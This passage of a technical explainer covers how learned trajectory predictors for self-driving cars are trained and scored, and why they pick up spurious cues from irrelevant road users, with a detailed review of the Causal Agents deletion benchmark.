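# Failure modes of learned trajectory prediction in autonomous driving

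## How a trajectory predictor works and how it is scored

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, is the part of a self-driving system that estimates where nearby road users will be over the next several seconds. It runs between perception and planning. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) into a list of cars, cyclists and pedestrians with positions, speeds and headings. Planning picks the path the car will take. The planner needs forecasts because a gap that is open now may close before the car reaches it.

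The simplest forecast assumes that everyone keeps their present speed and heading, and it soon becomes inaccurate. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) extrapolated vehicles' paths at constant velocity over eight seconds and measured an average error of 11 metres. A fairly small neural network with access to the map and the neighbouring traffic reduced the error to 1.34 metres, although it had six attempts at each path and the extrapolation had one. Forecasts now come mostly from neural networks trained on recorded traffic. The recordings do not normally mark which road users affect which others, so a network can come to rely on a parked car or a distant pedestrian that has no bearing on the motion it predicts. When the scene changes, the network may then miss a turn or predict one that does not happen.

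A trajectory predictor takes a map and the recent motion of road users, and outputs likely future paths. Each road user in the input is called an agent. The target agent is the one whose future the model predicts (in some tests, the self-driving car itself), and the others are surrounding agents.

### From tracks to paths

Two public collections of recorded traffic recur throughout this field. The robotaxi company Waymo published the first, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in 2021. It contains 103,354 segments of 20 seconds, sampled ten times a second, according to Waymo's *Motion* page. Ettinger and colleagues selected the segments from six US cities by searching a much larger archive for merges, unprotected turns (turns across traffic without a protecting signal) and other close interactions. The second collection, nuScenes, is far smaller, with 1,000 segments of 20 seconds from two cities,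 totaling about 5.5 hours and sampled twice a second, according to Ettinger and colleagues. Its prediction task covers only vehicles and requires predictions up to six seconds ahead.

In the Waymo data, a predictor receives eleven samples of every agent's track, covering one second of history and the present moment. Each sample contains the agent's position, velocity, heading and size, and a flag for whether the sensors had a valid measurement. The map uses lines and polygons to represent lane centres, road edges, crosswalks and stop signs, and the traffic signals are listed with the lanes they control. More than 32 agents appear in 46% of the scenes.

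The encoder turns each agent and each piece of map into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mode-as-Sequence*, describe the steps in QCNet, a widely used encoder. QCNet first relates map elements to one another. It then relates each agent's present to its own past, each agent to the map, and the agents to one another. It runs these three operations in sequence, twice.

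All of these operations are forms of attention. From each vector the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the target's query with the key of every other agent, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}}\right)V$$

Here D is the length of the vectors. The softmax function never returns exactly zero, so every agent that enters the operation has at least a slight influence on the target's vector. Training has to reduce the influence of irrelevant agents because the formula does not remove them.

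Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, treat this mixing of agents as a separate stage, an "interactor" between encoder and decoder, and all the models they examined have one. Including surrounding agents improves predictions, at least on average. In the experiments of Ettinger and colleagues, a network given only the target's own history had an error of 2.63 metres for vehicles, and modelling the interactions between agents cut this to 1.67 metres. When the input included the road map, the same addition reduced the error only from 1.54 to 1.36 metres. Neighbouring cars may have been substituting for the map, since a line of moving traffic shows where the lanes go.

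The decoder produces the forecast. In a common design, it starts from K learned vectors, one for each mode (a distinct possible future, such as going straight or turning right). Each vector attends to the encoded scene, and a small network then converts it into a path and a confidence score. K is usually six in the final output, so for the car at the intersection, the planner would receive six paths on the map, each with a confidence score.

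### Training on one future per scene

A recording shows only the path the car took, though it might reasonably have taken another. Penalising all six predicted paths for their distance from the recorded one tends to make them converge. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as mode collapse, in which the network learns nearly the same path for every mode.

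The usual remedy is winner-take-all training. The procedure finds the predicted path closest to the recorded one and corrects only that path. With $y_t$ for the true position at time t, $\hat y_{k,t}$ for the position on path k, and $p_k$ for that path's probability, the loss for one scene is

$$L=-\log p_{k^*}-\sum_{t}\log \mathcal N(y_t\mid \hat y_{k^*,t},\Sigma_{k^*,t}),\qquad k^*=\arg\min_k\lVert \hat y_k-y\rVert$$

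where $\mathcal N$ is a normal distribution centred on the predicted position and Σ is its spread. The second term pulls the winning path towards the truth. The first raises the winner's probability, and since the probabilities sum to one, the others fall. A path that loses in this scene keeps its shape and is free to specialise in some other manoeuvre.

This works well for the shapes of the paths but rather badly for their probabilities. Wu and colleagues show that the loss behaves like K-means, a clustering method that assigns each data point wholly to its nearest centre. If there are more paths than real manoeuvres, several paths share one manoeuvre and each gets only a fraction of its probability, so a likely right turn can be predicted as many right turns that each have a low probability.

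The researchers tested the consequences on three models that each generate 64 candidate paths, which are then reduced to five. For one model, Wayformer, keeping the five most probable paths on nuScenes gave an average error of 3.30 metres, while merging neighbouring candidates into five gave 1.44 metres. The candidates included good paths that the probabilities failed to pick out. When the researchers kept the 64 paths fixed and retrained only the scores, the error of the top five fell from 3.30 to 2.42 metres.

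### Predicting agents separately or together

A marginal predictor forecasts each target agent separately. It may use the neighbours' past motion, but it does not predict which of their futures would occur with which of the target's. For example, when two cars arrive together at a four-way stop, only one can go first, but a marginal predictor may give each a 60% chance of doing so. Its most probable paths then have both cars entering the intersection at once.

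A joint predictor outputs futures for the whole scene. For example, the first car goes and the second waits in one future, and the order is reversed in another. Assembling these futures from marginal forecasts becomes unmanageable, because six paths for each of eight agents allow almost 1.7 million combinations. Ettinger and colleagues trained the same simple network as a marginal predictor and as a joint one, and tested both on pairs of interacting agents. The vehicle errors were identical at three seconds. At eight seconds, the error was 3.81 metres for the joint version and 4.16 for the marginal one, a modest gain that appears once the agents have had time to respond to each other.

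Waymo runs a benchmark for each task. In *Motion Prediction*, models forecast up to eight agents in a scene separately, and in *Interaction Prediction*, they predict up to six joint futures for two interacting agents.

### The standard scores

The most common score is the minimum average displacement error, minADE. It is the average distance in metres between the true path and the closest of the K predicted paths. The minimum final displacement error, minFDE, compares only the endpoints, at the last time step T:

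$$\text{minADE}=\min_k \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_{k,t}-y_t\rVert,\qquad \text{minFDE}=\min_k\lVert \hat y_{k,T}-y_T\rVert$$

For joint forecasts the minimum runs over whole-scene futures, so both agents have to be right in the same one.

Miss rate is the share of the N targets for which no predicted endpoint falls inside a window W around the true endpoint:

$$\text{MR}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\left[\,\hat y_{n,k,T}\notin W(y_{n,T})\ \text{for every } k\,\right]$$

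Waymo's window at eight seconds allows errors of up to 3 metres sideways and 6 metres along the direction of travel. Both limits are halved for slow agents.

Mean average precision, mAP, brings in the confidence scores. Waymo sorts the targets into eight buckets by what they really did: straight, left, right, stationary and so on. Within a bucket it ranks all predicted paths by confidence and counts a path as correct if it lands in the window, with at most one correct path per target. Precision is the share of paths so far that are correct, and recall is the share of targets found. The score averages the area under the precision–recall curve over the buckets:

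$$\text{mAP}=\frac18\sum_{b=1}^{8}\int_0^1 \text{precision}_b(r)\,dr$$

Because each maneuver bucket has equal weight, right turns count as much as straight driving, which would otherwise dominate the score. Waymo ranks its leaderboards by soft mAP, a variant of mAP that ignores extra correct paths instead of counting them as errors.

Negative log-likelihood, NLL, asks how much probability the whole forecast placed on what happened:

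$$\text{NLL}=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal N(y_t\mid\hat y_{k,t},\Sigma_{k,t})$$

Lower is better for every score here except mAP. As Jost and colleagues point out, nuScenes and Waymo results are not directly comparable, because nuScenes reports errors at six seconds while Waymo averages them over three, five and eight seconds.

An invented example shows how much these scores differ. A predictor outputs six paths for the car at the intersection. Five go straight, each with a probability of 19%, and the sixth turns right, with a probability of 5%. The car turns right and follows the sixth path almost exactly, while the straight paths end 50 metres from where the car does. The table compares this forecast with one that has the same paths but gives the right turn 95% and each straight path 1%.

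| Score when the car turns right | Right turn at 5% | Right turn at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| minADE, six paths | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| minFDE, six paths | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Miss | no | no |
| minFDE, most probable path only | 50 m | 0.5 m |
| Average precision, this scene alone | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Share of NLL due to the path's probability | 3.00 | 0.05 |

The metrics in the first three rows do not capture the difference. A planner using the first forecast would have good reason to plan for straight travel, yet minADE is still near zero because its formula does not include $p_k$. Ettinger and colleagues found in practice that minADE kept improving as they allowed more paths, regardless of the confidence assigned to those paths.

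If one in twenty cars with this history turns right, the 5% forecast was sound and the car did the less likely thing. A single recording cannot show how often such cars turn right. Averaging NLL over many scenes can help, since the average is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies.

Real models show a similar but smaller gap. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) lists results on Argoverse 2, a third dataset, with 250,000 scenes and a six-second horizon. For DONUT, one of the strongest models listed, the closest of six predicted endpoints is on average 1.16 metres from the true endpoint, while the endpoint of its most probable path is 4.06 metres away. *PanguMotion* (2026) treats the single-path score as reflecting practical decision-making and the six-path score as measuring coverage. A paper that reports only the six-path score leaves out much of what a planner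 needs.

The scores also conflict. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) point out in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* that minFDE rewards clustering several paths within the most likely manoeuvre, to get one of them very close, while mAP and miss rate reward spreading them out. Many models therefore do well on one benchmark and poorly on another. Optimising for minFDE would produce roughly five near-identical straight paths and a single right turn.

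### Which models lead in 2026

Two families of attention-based models perform best. The older is the query-based encoder–decoder described above, which includes MTR, QCNet and DeMo. The newer family, which includes DONUT and MoCAR, drops the separate encoder and extends the track piece by piece, as a language model extends a text, so it can update which lanes and neighbours are relevant as the predicted car moves. The earlier MotionLM (2023) also generated motion step by step but kept a separate scene encoder.

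The families perform almost equally well on Argoverse 2. Xu and colleagues report a minFDE of 1.16 metres for DONUT and 1.17 for DeMo, while DeMo has the better minADE, 0.61 metres against DONUT's 0.63. They report similar results for their own model.

On the Waymo data, which family does best depends on the task. Zhou and colleagues won the 2025 interaction challenge with Parallel ModeSeq, a query-based model that conditions each mode on the earlier ones so that later paths do not repeat them. Its joint minADE was 0.77 metres, compared with 0.92 for the next best entry they list. For separate forecasts, Knoche and colleagues report the best results on all of the benchmark's metrics with DONUT-NLL, a version of DONUT that they trained on likelihood instead of winner-take-all. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is holding no formal challenges in 2026, although its leaderboards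 remain open.

### Open-loop tests and spurious correlations

All the scores above come from open-loop testing, which compares a model's output with a recording that the output cannot affect. Planners can be tested this way too. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) tests a planner that uses the predictions to compute a five-second path for the self-driving car, and measures how far that path strays from the one the car really took. In closed-loop testing, the predictions steer a vehicle, usually a simulated one, and its actions change what happens next. If the vehicle brakes for a predicted turn that never happens, the car behind has to brake too. Because open-loop testing leaves out these effects, a low open-loop error does not guarantee good closed-loop driving.

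Distribution shift is a difference between the scenes a model was trained on and those it is later used on, such as a new city or an unusual mix of traffic. It exposes spurious correlations, which are patterns that help prediction in the training data but do not cause the motion, and so can fail elsewhere. Suppose that in some dataset, drivers turn right more often at intersections where cars are parked along the near kerb. A network could learn to predict right turns from the parked cars. It would then do worse at the same intersections when the kerb is empty, even though drivers would behave the same way.

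Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, made this idea testable. A causal agent is one whose presence influences how a human driver in the target's place would drive. A non-causal agent is one whose removal would leave the target's true path unchanged. If X is the scene, ΔX the removal of non-causal agents, and f the real process that leads from a scene to the path Y, then

$$f(X+\Delta X)=f(X)=Y$$

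and a robust predictor should give the same forecast for both scenes. Roelofs and colleagues built a benchmark on this condition by deleting non-causal agents from Waymo scenes.

Ordinary test scores are poorly suited to detecting a model's reliance on spurious patterns. Ettinger and colleagues split the Waymo data into training and test sets by recording date and vehicle, so both sets come from the same six cities and the same search for interesting scenes. Learning a spurious pattern that appears throughout the data therefore lowers test error as well as training loss.

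## How irrelevant road users come to predict motion

Irrelevant road users help predict the target agent's motion because they respond to the same conditions. Traffic signals determine who moves, the road layout limits where they can go, and traffic density affects their speed. When a light turns red, the target and the car in the next lane both brake. Neither driver is reacting to the other, but the second car's motion is still good evidence of what the target is doing.

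A causal graph represents this with arrows that run from causes to effects. Let C be the shared conditions, A an irrelevant surrounding agent, L the car directly ahead of the target, and Y the target's future path:

$$A\leftarrow C\rightarrow Y,\qquad C\rightarrow L\rightarrow Y$$

The car ahead has an arrow to Y because the target has to brake when that car does. Agent A has no arrow to Y but still correlates with it through C, a confounder. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw a similar graph in *CADET* for networks that plan a self-driving car's path. Their confounders include weather, road geometry, traffic density and biases in data collection.

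Recordings show P(Y | A), which is how often the target turns when A is present. The causal question is how often it would turn if someone placed A in the scene and left everything else alone, written P(Y | do(A)). If C is known, the backdoor adjustment formula gives the answer:

$$P(Y\mid do(A))=\sum_c P(Y\mid A,\,C=c)\,P(C=c)$$

The formula compares scenes with the same signal phase, layout and density, then averages over how common each combination is. For an irrelevant agent, P(Y | A, C=c) equals P(Y | C=c), so the sum reduces to P(Y), and adding or removing the agent does not affect Y. Ordinary training fits P(Y | A) instead.

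*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius et al., 2024) describes how a predictor's reliance on the correlation between two cars' motion could cause a crash. The cars travel along nearly identical paths until they reach an intersection, where one turns left. The predictor forecasts that this car will keep following the other, and a self-driving car that acts on the forecast could collide with the turning car.

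### An invented count of right turns

All numbers in this example are invented. A predictor trains on 1,000 recorded approaches to an intersection, 300 of which end in a right turn. The cross street leads to a row of shops. When the shops are open, more drivers turn right towards them and there are more stationary cars along the street, but the predictor's input does not include opening hours. Stationary cars appear on the cross street in 270 of the 300 right-turn approaches and in 70 of the other 700.

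| Cross street | Right turn | No right turn | Total | Share turning right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary cars present | 270 | 70 | 340 | 79% |
| No stationary cars | 30 | 630 | 660 | 4.5% |
| All approaches | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |

A model that uses this cue gives a right turn a probability of 79% when the cars are present and 4.5% when they are absent. Both figures match the recordings, but the drivers turn because of the shops and would do so whether or not cars were parked there. If the city bans parking on the street, 30% of drivers still turn right, but the model gives each of those turns a probability of 4.5%. If residents start parking there all day, the model gives a right turn a probability of 79% even though most drivers don't turn right.

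A turn with a probability of 4.5% can also disappear from the output, since several of the K paths may represent the same manoeuvre. Some of the largest failures that Roelofs and colleagues examined came from deletions that changed which manoeuvres appeared in the output.

### Why training favours the cue and validation hides it

The training loss described earlier includes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. In the invented example, a model that ignores the parked cars and always gives a right turn a 30% probability has an average loss of 0.61, while one that uses the cars has an average loss of 0.29. Training therefore strongly favours using the cars. After the parking ban, however, the model that uses them would have a loss of 0.96, considerably worse than if it had never used them.

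The general rule comes from information theory. If X is the rest of the input, the lowest average loss that any model can reach is the conditional entropy H, and adding agent A changes it by

$$H(Y\mid X,A)=H(Y\mid X)-I(Y;A\mid X)$$

The last term, the mutual information, measures how much A reveals about Y beyond what X already reveals. It is never negative, and it does not depend on the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. A car that brakes at the same light as the target can therefore lower the loss as much as a car that makes the target brake.

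A predictor whose input contained all of C would gain nothing from A, but C includes things that no sensor records, such as where the driver is going. Even when the input includes the map and the signals, a network can often get the same information from traffic, so it can fit the data using either source. Roelofs and colleagues gave the map and the signals to every model they tested, but still found scenes in which deleting non-causal agents led to predictions that broke the rules of the road. They suggest that the models had been inferring the drivable area from the other cars. They base this on individual examples, which cannot show how common it is.

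Jost and colleagues found another sign that the data don't determine which agents a model learns to rely on. They trained one model five times on the same recordings, changing only the random seed, and measured which surrounding agents improved each version's forecasts. The five versions agreed on these agents little more than they would have by chance.

Ahmadi and colleagues provide some direct evidence that non-causal cues improve test scores. They trained the same predictor with and without a filter that learns to suppress irrelevant agents. The unfiltered version had a slightly lower minADE, 0.385 metres against 0.395, which the researchers attribute to spurious features. However, the filter's choices matched human labels of causal agents poorly, with an area under the precision–recall curve of only 0.37, where 1 would be perfect. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from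 suppressing cars that did matter.

Validation data from the same source cannot show that the cue is spurious, because the model that uses it would again have a loss of about 0.29 on another 1,000 approaches from the same streets. Testing in several places helps only if the correlation differs between them. Guo and colleagues note that the data alone cannot distinguish a cause from a spurious pattern that holds in every recorded environment. Their method therefore uses outside information, such as whether an object could physically reach the car's path.

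Validation does catch patterns that are coincidences in the training sample, such as a particular number of cars in a distant parking lot. On nuScenes, Jost and colleagues found that unhelpful agents harmed predictions much more on validation scenes than on training scenes, which suggests this kind of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues found that overfitted models, identified by rising validation error, were more sensitive to the deletion of non-causal agents. More recordings from the same streets would reduce these coincidental patterns but would not remove the link between parked cars and right turns.

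Another possible explanation for the sensitivity is that scenes with few agents are rare in the training data. A model can then fail when cars are deleted because the sparser scene is unfamiliar, even if it did not rely on any particular deleted car. Roelofs and colleagues list this among their hypotheses, and their experiments do not rule it out.

### What attention weights measure

*Importance is in your attention* (2022) proposes using a network's attention to rank surrounding agents by how much they matter. This seems easy, since the network computes attention weights anyway. Each agent's score is the length of the vector it contributes to the self-driving car's own vector. This is better than using the weight alone, because an agent with a large weight and a very short value vector contributes almost nothing.

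Training sets these weights by minimising the same loss as before. In the invented example, the parked cars halve the loss, so a network that attended to them would do well, and they would appear important. The score would accurately describe what the network uses, but not what makes drivers turn.

*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses attention to decide which pedestrians' forecasts deserve the most weight in training. The paper says that the model learns correlations between the planner's path and the pedestrians' paths, and concludes that agents that cause larger reactions get larger coefficients. This treats correlation as causation. Most of the correlation may well be causal where the planner's main task is to avoid those pedestrians, but recorded city traffic has too many shared causes for the inference to be safe.

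Stacking layers makes attention weights harder to interpret. After the first attention operation, each agent's vector already contains information about the others, so a high weight on the car ahead in a later layer may partly reflect information mixed in earlier from a parked car.

Researchers also dispute whether attention weights show what the network itself relies on. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied networks that process text and found that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same output. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) argues that they had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them, and so treated each weight as if it could vary independently of the trained model. The dispute matters less for trajectory prediction, because even if the weights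 do show what a network relies on, other evidence is needed to determine whether the target's driver would have reacted.

### The target's own past motion

The target's own track is another shortcut a network can learn. It is usually excellent evidence of where the target will go, since a car travelling at 50 km/h will be roughly 14 metres further along a second later almost regardless of its neighbours. The problem arises when the network relies on past motion instead of the reason behind it. A car already slowing in front of a stop sign will probably stop, and a network can learn this without learning anything about stop signs.

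In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) describe a problem they dealt with in a Waymo network that drove a car by imitating human drivers. A network trained on human driving may learn to stop only when it sees that the car has already been decelerating. During training, the human driver always starts the deceleration. When the network drives, the past motion it sees is its own, so it never starts to decelerate and the car never stops.

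The paper's remedy was to remove the car's past motion from a random half of the training examples, so that the network had to predict the car's next motion from its present position and the rest of the scene. In 20 simulated scenarios with a stop sign and 20 without, the final model behaved correctly every time. But all the models in the paper used this remedy, so the experiments do not show how much it contributed.

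de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave a general account of the problem. In their example, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This works on recordings, including held-out ones, and fails on the road because the light is an effect of braking. The same network with the dashboard masked has to attend to the pedestrian, and drives well. The telltale symptom of causal confusion is that more information produces a worse driver.

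The researchers demonstrated this in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the input, as a number in the corner of the screen in the games. In Pong, the network with the extra number had a lower validation loss and scored fewer points. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared a network that saw the car's own past path with one that did not:

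| Input | Validation perplexity (lower is better) | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With past path | 0.834 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without past path | 0.989 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with the history predicted the held-out data better than the one without it, but collided about twice as often. The collision counts vary widely, but the network with the history also did worse on distance driven and interventions.

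de Haan and colleagues also tested random removal of inputs, modelled on ChauffeurNet. It helped in both control tasks and in only one of three video games. Their own method did better: it trained a policy that could run on any subset of the inputs, tried different subsets in the environment, and kept the one that earned the most reward. Trial and error of this kind is hard to carry over to public roads. A year later, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) concentrated on the previous action as the misleading cue, which it calls the copycat problem, and offered a remedy that needs only recordings.

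*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same reliance on a car's own past speed and acceleration, still present in end-to-end driving models (covered in a later section). These models score very well in open-loop tests, but in closed-loop driving, small deviations feed back through the history and grow.

The danger is smaller for a model that forecasts other people's cars, because the tracks in its input come from real drivers and its errors do not feed back into that input in the same way. It still tends to recognise a turn late, after the car has begun to slow or steer, when a human observer might have expected the turn from the car's lane. Hiding the history also has a drawback that the imitation studies did not measure. A predictor without the target's track has to rely more on the surroundings, which include the parked cars on the cross street as well as the stop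 sign.

### When an irrelevant road user is good evidence

A predictor should not ignore every non-causal agent. Suppose a truck blocks the sensors' view of a traffic light that is green half the time. The car in the next lane moves off in 95% of green phases and, because drivers occasionally jump the light, in 5% of red ones (these numbers are invented too). Seeing it move raises the probability of green from 50% to 95%. That car does not cause the target to go, but a forecast that left it out would be much worse.

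Some inputs force a model to infer what it can't observe from the behavior of other road users. ChauffeurNet's picture of the scene used the same shade of grey for lanes with a green light and lanes whose light was unknown, so when the perception system missed a red light, the only evidence was how other traffic behaved. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in driving models, has a separate label for pairs of road users that share an unobserved cause, such as two vehicles that brake simultaneously for a hazard outside the camera's view. A self-driving car behind them should treat either vehicle's braking as evidence of a hazard.

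This complicates the robustness condition of Roelofs and colleagues, under which a forecast should stay the same when non-causal agents are removed. The condition is justified if the predictor receives all the information the driver can see. But if the traffic light is hidden from the predictor, removing those agents changes the best available forecast even though the driver's path stays the same.

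Relevance also depends on the manoeuvre. *CausalDriveBench* notes that a vehicle on the left may be irrelevant to a car going straight but matter if that car is going to change lanes to the left. Unlike a planner, which has its own intended route as input, a predictor has to work without the target's. It may therefore need a surrounding agent to predict one possible path, even if that agent is irrelevant to the path in the recording.

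The usefulness of a non-causal cue depends largely on what maintains the correlation. Signal controllers are built to avoid giving conflicting traffic a green light at the same time, so waiting cross traffic suggests a green light for the target in almost any city. The link between parked cars and right turns, however, depends on one street's shops and parking rules. Even a dependable cue should lose its influence once better evidence is available. For example, if the car in the next lane moves off on a left-turn arrow while the target's light is visibly red, a predictor should no longer treat that car's movement as evidence that the target will move.

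Low sensitivity to deleting road users is an incomplete goal. Ahmadi and colleagues observe that a model that ignores all other road users would be perfectly robust to their removal but of little use in traffic.

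## What happens when irrelevant road users are deleted

A simple way to test whether a predictor relies on irrelevant road users is to delete them from a recorded scene and run the predictor again. A robust predictor's forecasts would stay the same. Roelofs and colleagues at Google and Waymo ran this test on Waymo's validation scenes, and the errors of every model they tested changed, by ten centimetres or less in most scenes and by several metres in a few.

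### How people labelled the agents

Human labellers decided which agents matter. Each labeller watched a 20-second segment in a three-dimensional viewer and picked out every car, cyclist and pedestrian that would influence a human driver in the self-driving car's place at any moment. The instructions told labellers to include an agent when in doubt, because deleting a relevant agent can change the correct answer, while keeping an irrelevant one does little harm to the test.

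Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as causal if any of them picked it. All five agreed on most of the causal agents, but 24% were picked by only one person. Even under this generous rule, just 13% of the agents in an average scene are causal. Causal agents are on average 28.4 metres from the self-driving car, compared with 49.4 metres for all agents. Cyclists are the most likely to be causal, probably because they share the road with the car, while many vehicles are parked and many pedestrians are on the pavement.

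The predictors work on windows of about nine seconds cut from these segments, so an agent that mattered only before or after a window still counts as causal and stays in the scene. This makes the labels even more conservative.

### The deletions and the models

To delete an agent, the researchers set the flag for a valid sensor measurement to false at every time step. They made four altered versions of the data:

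- The main version removes all non-causal agents.
- The equal-number version removes only as many non-causal agents, chosen at random, as the scene has causal ones. A scene with five causal agents loses five irrelevant ones.
- The static version removes agents that move less than 10 centimetres, such as parked cars. It needs no labels, but it can also remove agents that matter, such as a car stopped in the target's lane.
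- The causal version removes all causal agents, to check that the models respond to them.

The tests covered six models built on three architectures. MultiPath++ (125 million parameters) is a recurrent network, while Wayformer (42 million) and Scene Transformer (15 million) use attention. MultiPath++ and Wayformer describe the scene relative to the target agent, and Scene Transformer uses one set of coordinates for all agents. One model of each architecture was trained to predict only the self-driving car. The other three, a MultiPath++ model and marginal and joint versions of Scene Transformer, were trained to predict all agents. Every test uses minADE to score six predicted paths for the self-driving car, averaged over three, five and eight seconds.

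### Changes that cancel out in the average

Suppose that deleting some parked cars raises the error in one scene from 0.3 to 0.5 metres and lowers it in another from 0.5 to 0.3 metres. The mean error is 0.4 metres before and after, although both forecasts changed. Roelofs and colleagues therefore measure the change in each scene, drop its sign, and then average over the n scenes:

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\text{minADE}_i^{\,\text{deleted}}-\text{minADE}_i^{\,\text{original}}\right|$$

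For the two scenes above, Abs(Δ) is 0.2 metres. The table gives the results for deleting all non-causal agents, with errors in metres.

| Model | minADE before | minADE after | Change in mean | Abs(Δ) | Abs(Δ) ÷ minADE before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | +5.1% | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | +6.0% | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | +3.3% | 0.101 | 25.7% |
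| MultiPath++, all agents | 0.900 | 0.945 | +5.0% | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| Scene Transformer, all agents, marginal | 0.305 | 0.328 | +7.5% | 0.081 | 26.6% |
| Scene Transformer, all agents, joint | 0.493 | 0.504 | +2.2% | 0.170 | 34.5% |

Deleting irrelevant road users raised the models' average error by 2 to 8%. The paper's best-known result, the 25 to 38% change in the last column, measures how far the error in a typical scene moved in either direction, compared with the model's usual error. It therefore doesn't mean that the models became 25 to 38% less accurate.

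Deleting irrelevant road users improved MultiPath++'s forecast in 43% of scenes. Combined with the figures in the table, this share implies that improvements and deteriorations averaged about 14 centimetres each. The mean got worse only because deteriorations were somewhat more common. This looks more like an almost arbitrary response to traffic that should not affect the model than a loss of useful information.

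The average also obscures large changes, which exceeded a metre in some scenes and reached as much as 8 metres in a few. In some of these scenes, the model no longer predicted the turn that the car made (a later section covers such failures). These large changes matter more for safety than the percentages do, because a planner can tolerate an extra 10 centimetres of error far more easily than a missing turn.

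The percentages are also a poor way to rank models. MultiPath++ trained on all agents has the largest Abs(Δ) in the table but the lowest percentage, because its error was already high before the deletions. The most accurate model did not have the lowest relative sensitivity. The joint Scene Transformer was more sensitive than the marginal one, and Roelofs and colleagues suspect that modelling all agents together leads it to give more weight to irrelevant ones.

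Deleting non-causal agents also lowered mAP for all six models. For MultiPath++, mAP fell from 0.554 to 0.524, while the miss rate rose only slightly, from 6.4% to 6.7%. Since mAP depends on the confidence scores, part of the drop may come from worse ranking of the predicted paths rather than from changes in their shapes.

### Relevant and irrelevant agents compared

Causal agents have nearly three times as much influence on the models' predictions as the same number of non-causal agents. Averaged over the six models, Abs(Δ) was 0.145 metres after deleting causal agents and 0.131 metres after deleting non-causal ones, but the second deletion removes far more agents. When the numbers are equal, Abs(Δ) for non-causal agents drops to 0.051 metres.

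Distance could explain some of this difference. Causal agents are closer on average, so a model that gave more weight to nearby traffic would show the same pattern without identifying which agents matter. Sensitivity generally declined when the deleted agents were farther away, most clearly for Wayformer, but the Scene Transformer models tended to be more sensitive to distant agents. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the Scene Transformer models' shared coordinates may be responsible, since distant agents have large coordinate values.

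A lower error after deleting causal agents is also hard to interpret. The human driver would probably have driven differently without those agents, but the test still compares the forecast with the original recording. A good predictor should change its forecast when those agents are deleted, and this may increase its measured error.

### Comparing forecasts without a true path

A deletion can change five of the six predicted paths without affecting minADE, and the recorded path is only one of several the driver might have taken. Roelofs and colleagues therefore added a measure that compares the forecasts made before and after the deletion, without using the recorded path.

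The procedure draws the six paths from the original scene on a grid of half-metre squares, filling in extra points so that fast-moving paths leave no gaps. It does the same for the six paths predicted after the deletion. The score, called intersection over union, is the number of squares that both sets cover, divided by the number that at least one of them covers:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|S_{\text{original}}\cap S_{\text{deleted}}|}{|S_{\text{original}}\cup S_{\text{deleted}}|}$$

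If each set covers 400 squares and they share 300, the union has 500 squares and the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means the paths cover the same squares, and a score of 0 means they share none.

For the three models trained only on the self-driving car, this measure gave results very similar to Abs(Δ). Equal-number deletion changed the forecasts least, and removing all non-causal or all causal agents changed them much more. This agreement shows that the sensitivity is not just a side effect of scoring against one recorded path.

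However, the overlap score does not measure speed or probability. If a deletion cut the probability of a right turn from 60% to 5% but did not change the shape of its path, the score would still be 1. The score would also not change if the model now predicted that the car would brake to half its speed along the same line, as long as another of the six paths covered the rest of that line.

A second measure in the paper is the smallest distance between any path predicted before the deletion and any path predicted after it. By this measure, Wayformer changed least when non-causal agents were deleted, but it also changed least when causal ones were, so it may respond less to other traffic in general. The measure is also weak, because a single path that barely changes keeps the distance near zero even if the other five are completely different.

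### Four possible explanations

Roelofs and colleagues propose four reasons for the sensitivity, and describe their evidence as preliminary.

One possible explanation is overfitting. MultiPath++ began to overfit after 210,000 training steps, and the researchers kept training it to 1 million. They then compared the two versions on the same scene with its non-causal agents deleted. The later version's most probable path slowed down for no apparent reason, even though the road was emptier. This comparison covers only one scene. As a later section describes, more training data also reduced sensitivity, which fits this explanation. Still, MultiPath++ trained on the full dataset had a relative change of 25.1%, so the available data did not remove the problem.

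The second explanation is distribution shift. The emptied scenes may be unlike those the models were trained on. The main test deletes 87% of the agents in an average scene, and all the models were more sensitive when a larger share was deleted. But deleting more agents also removes more spurious cues, so either explanation would account for this result.

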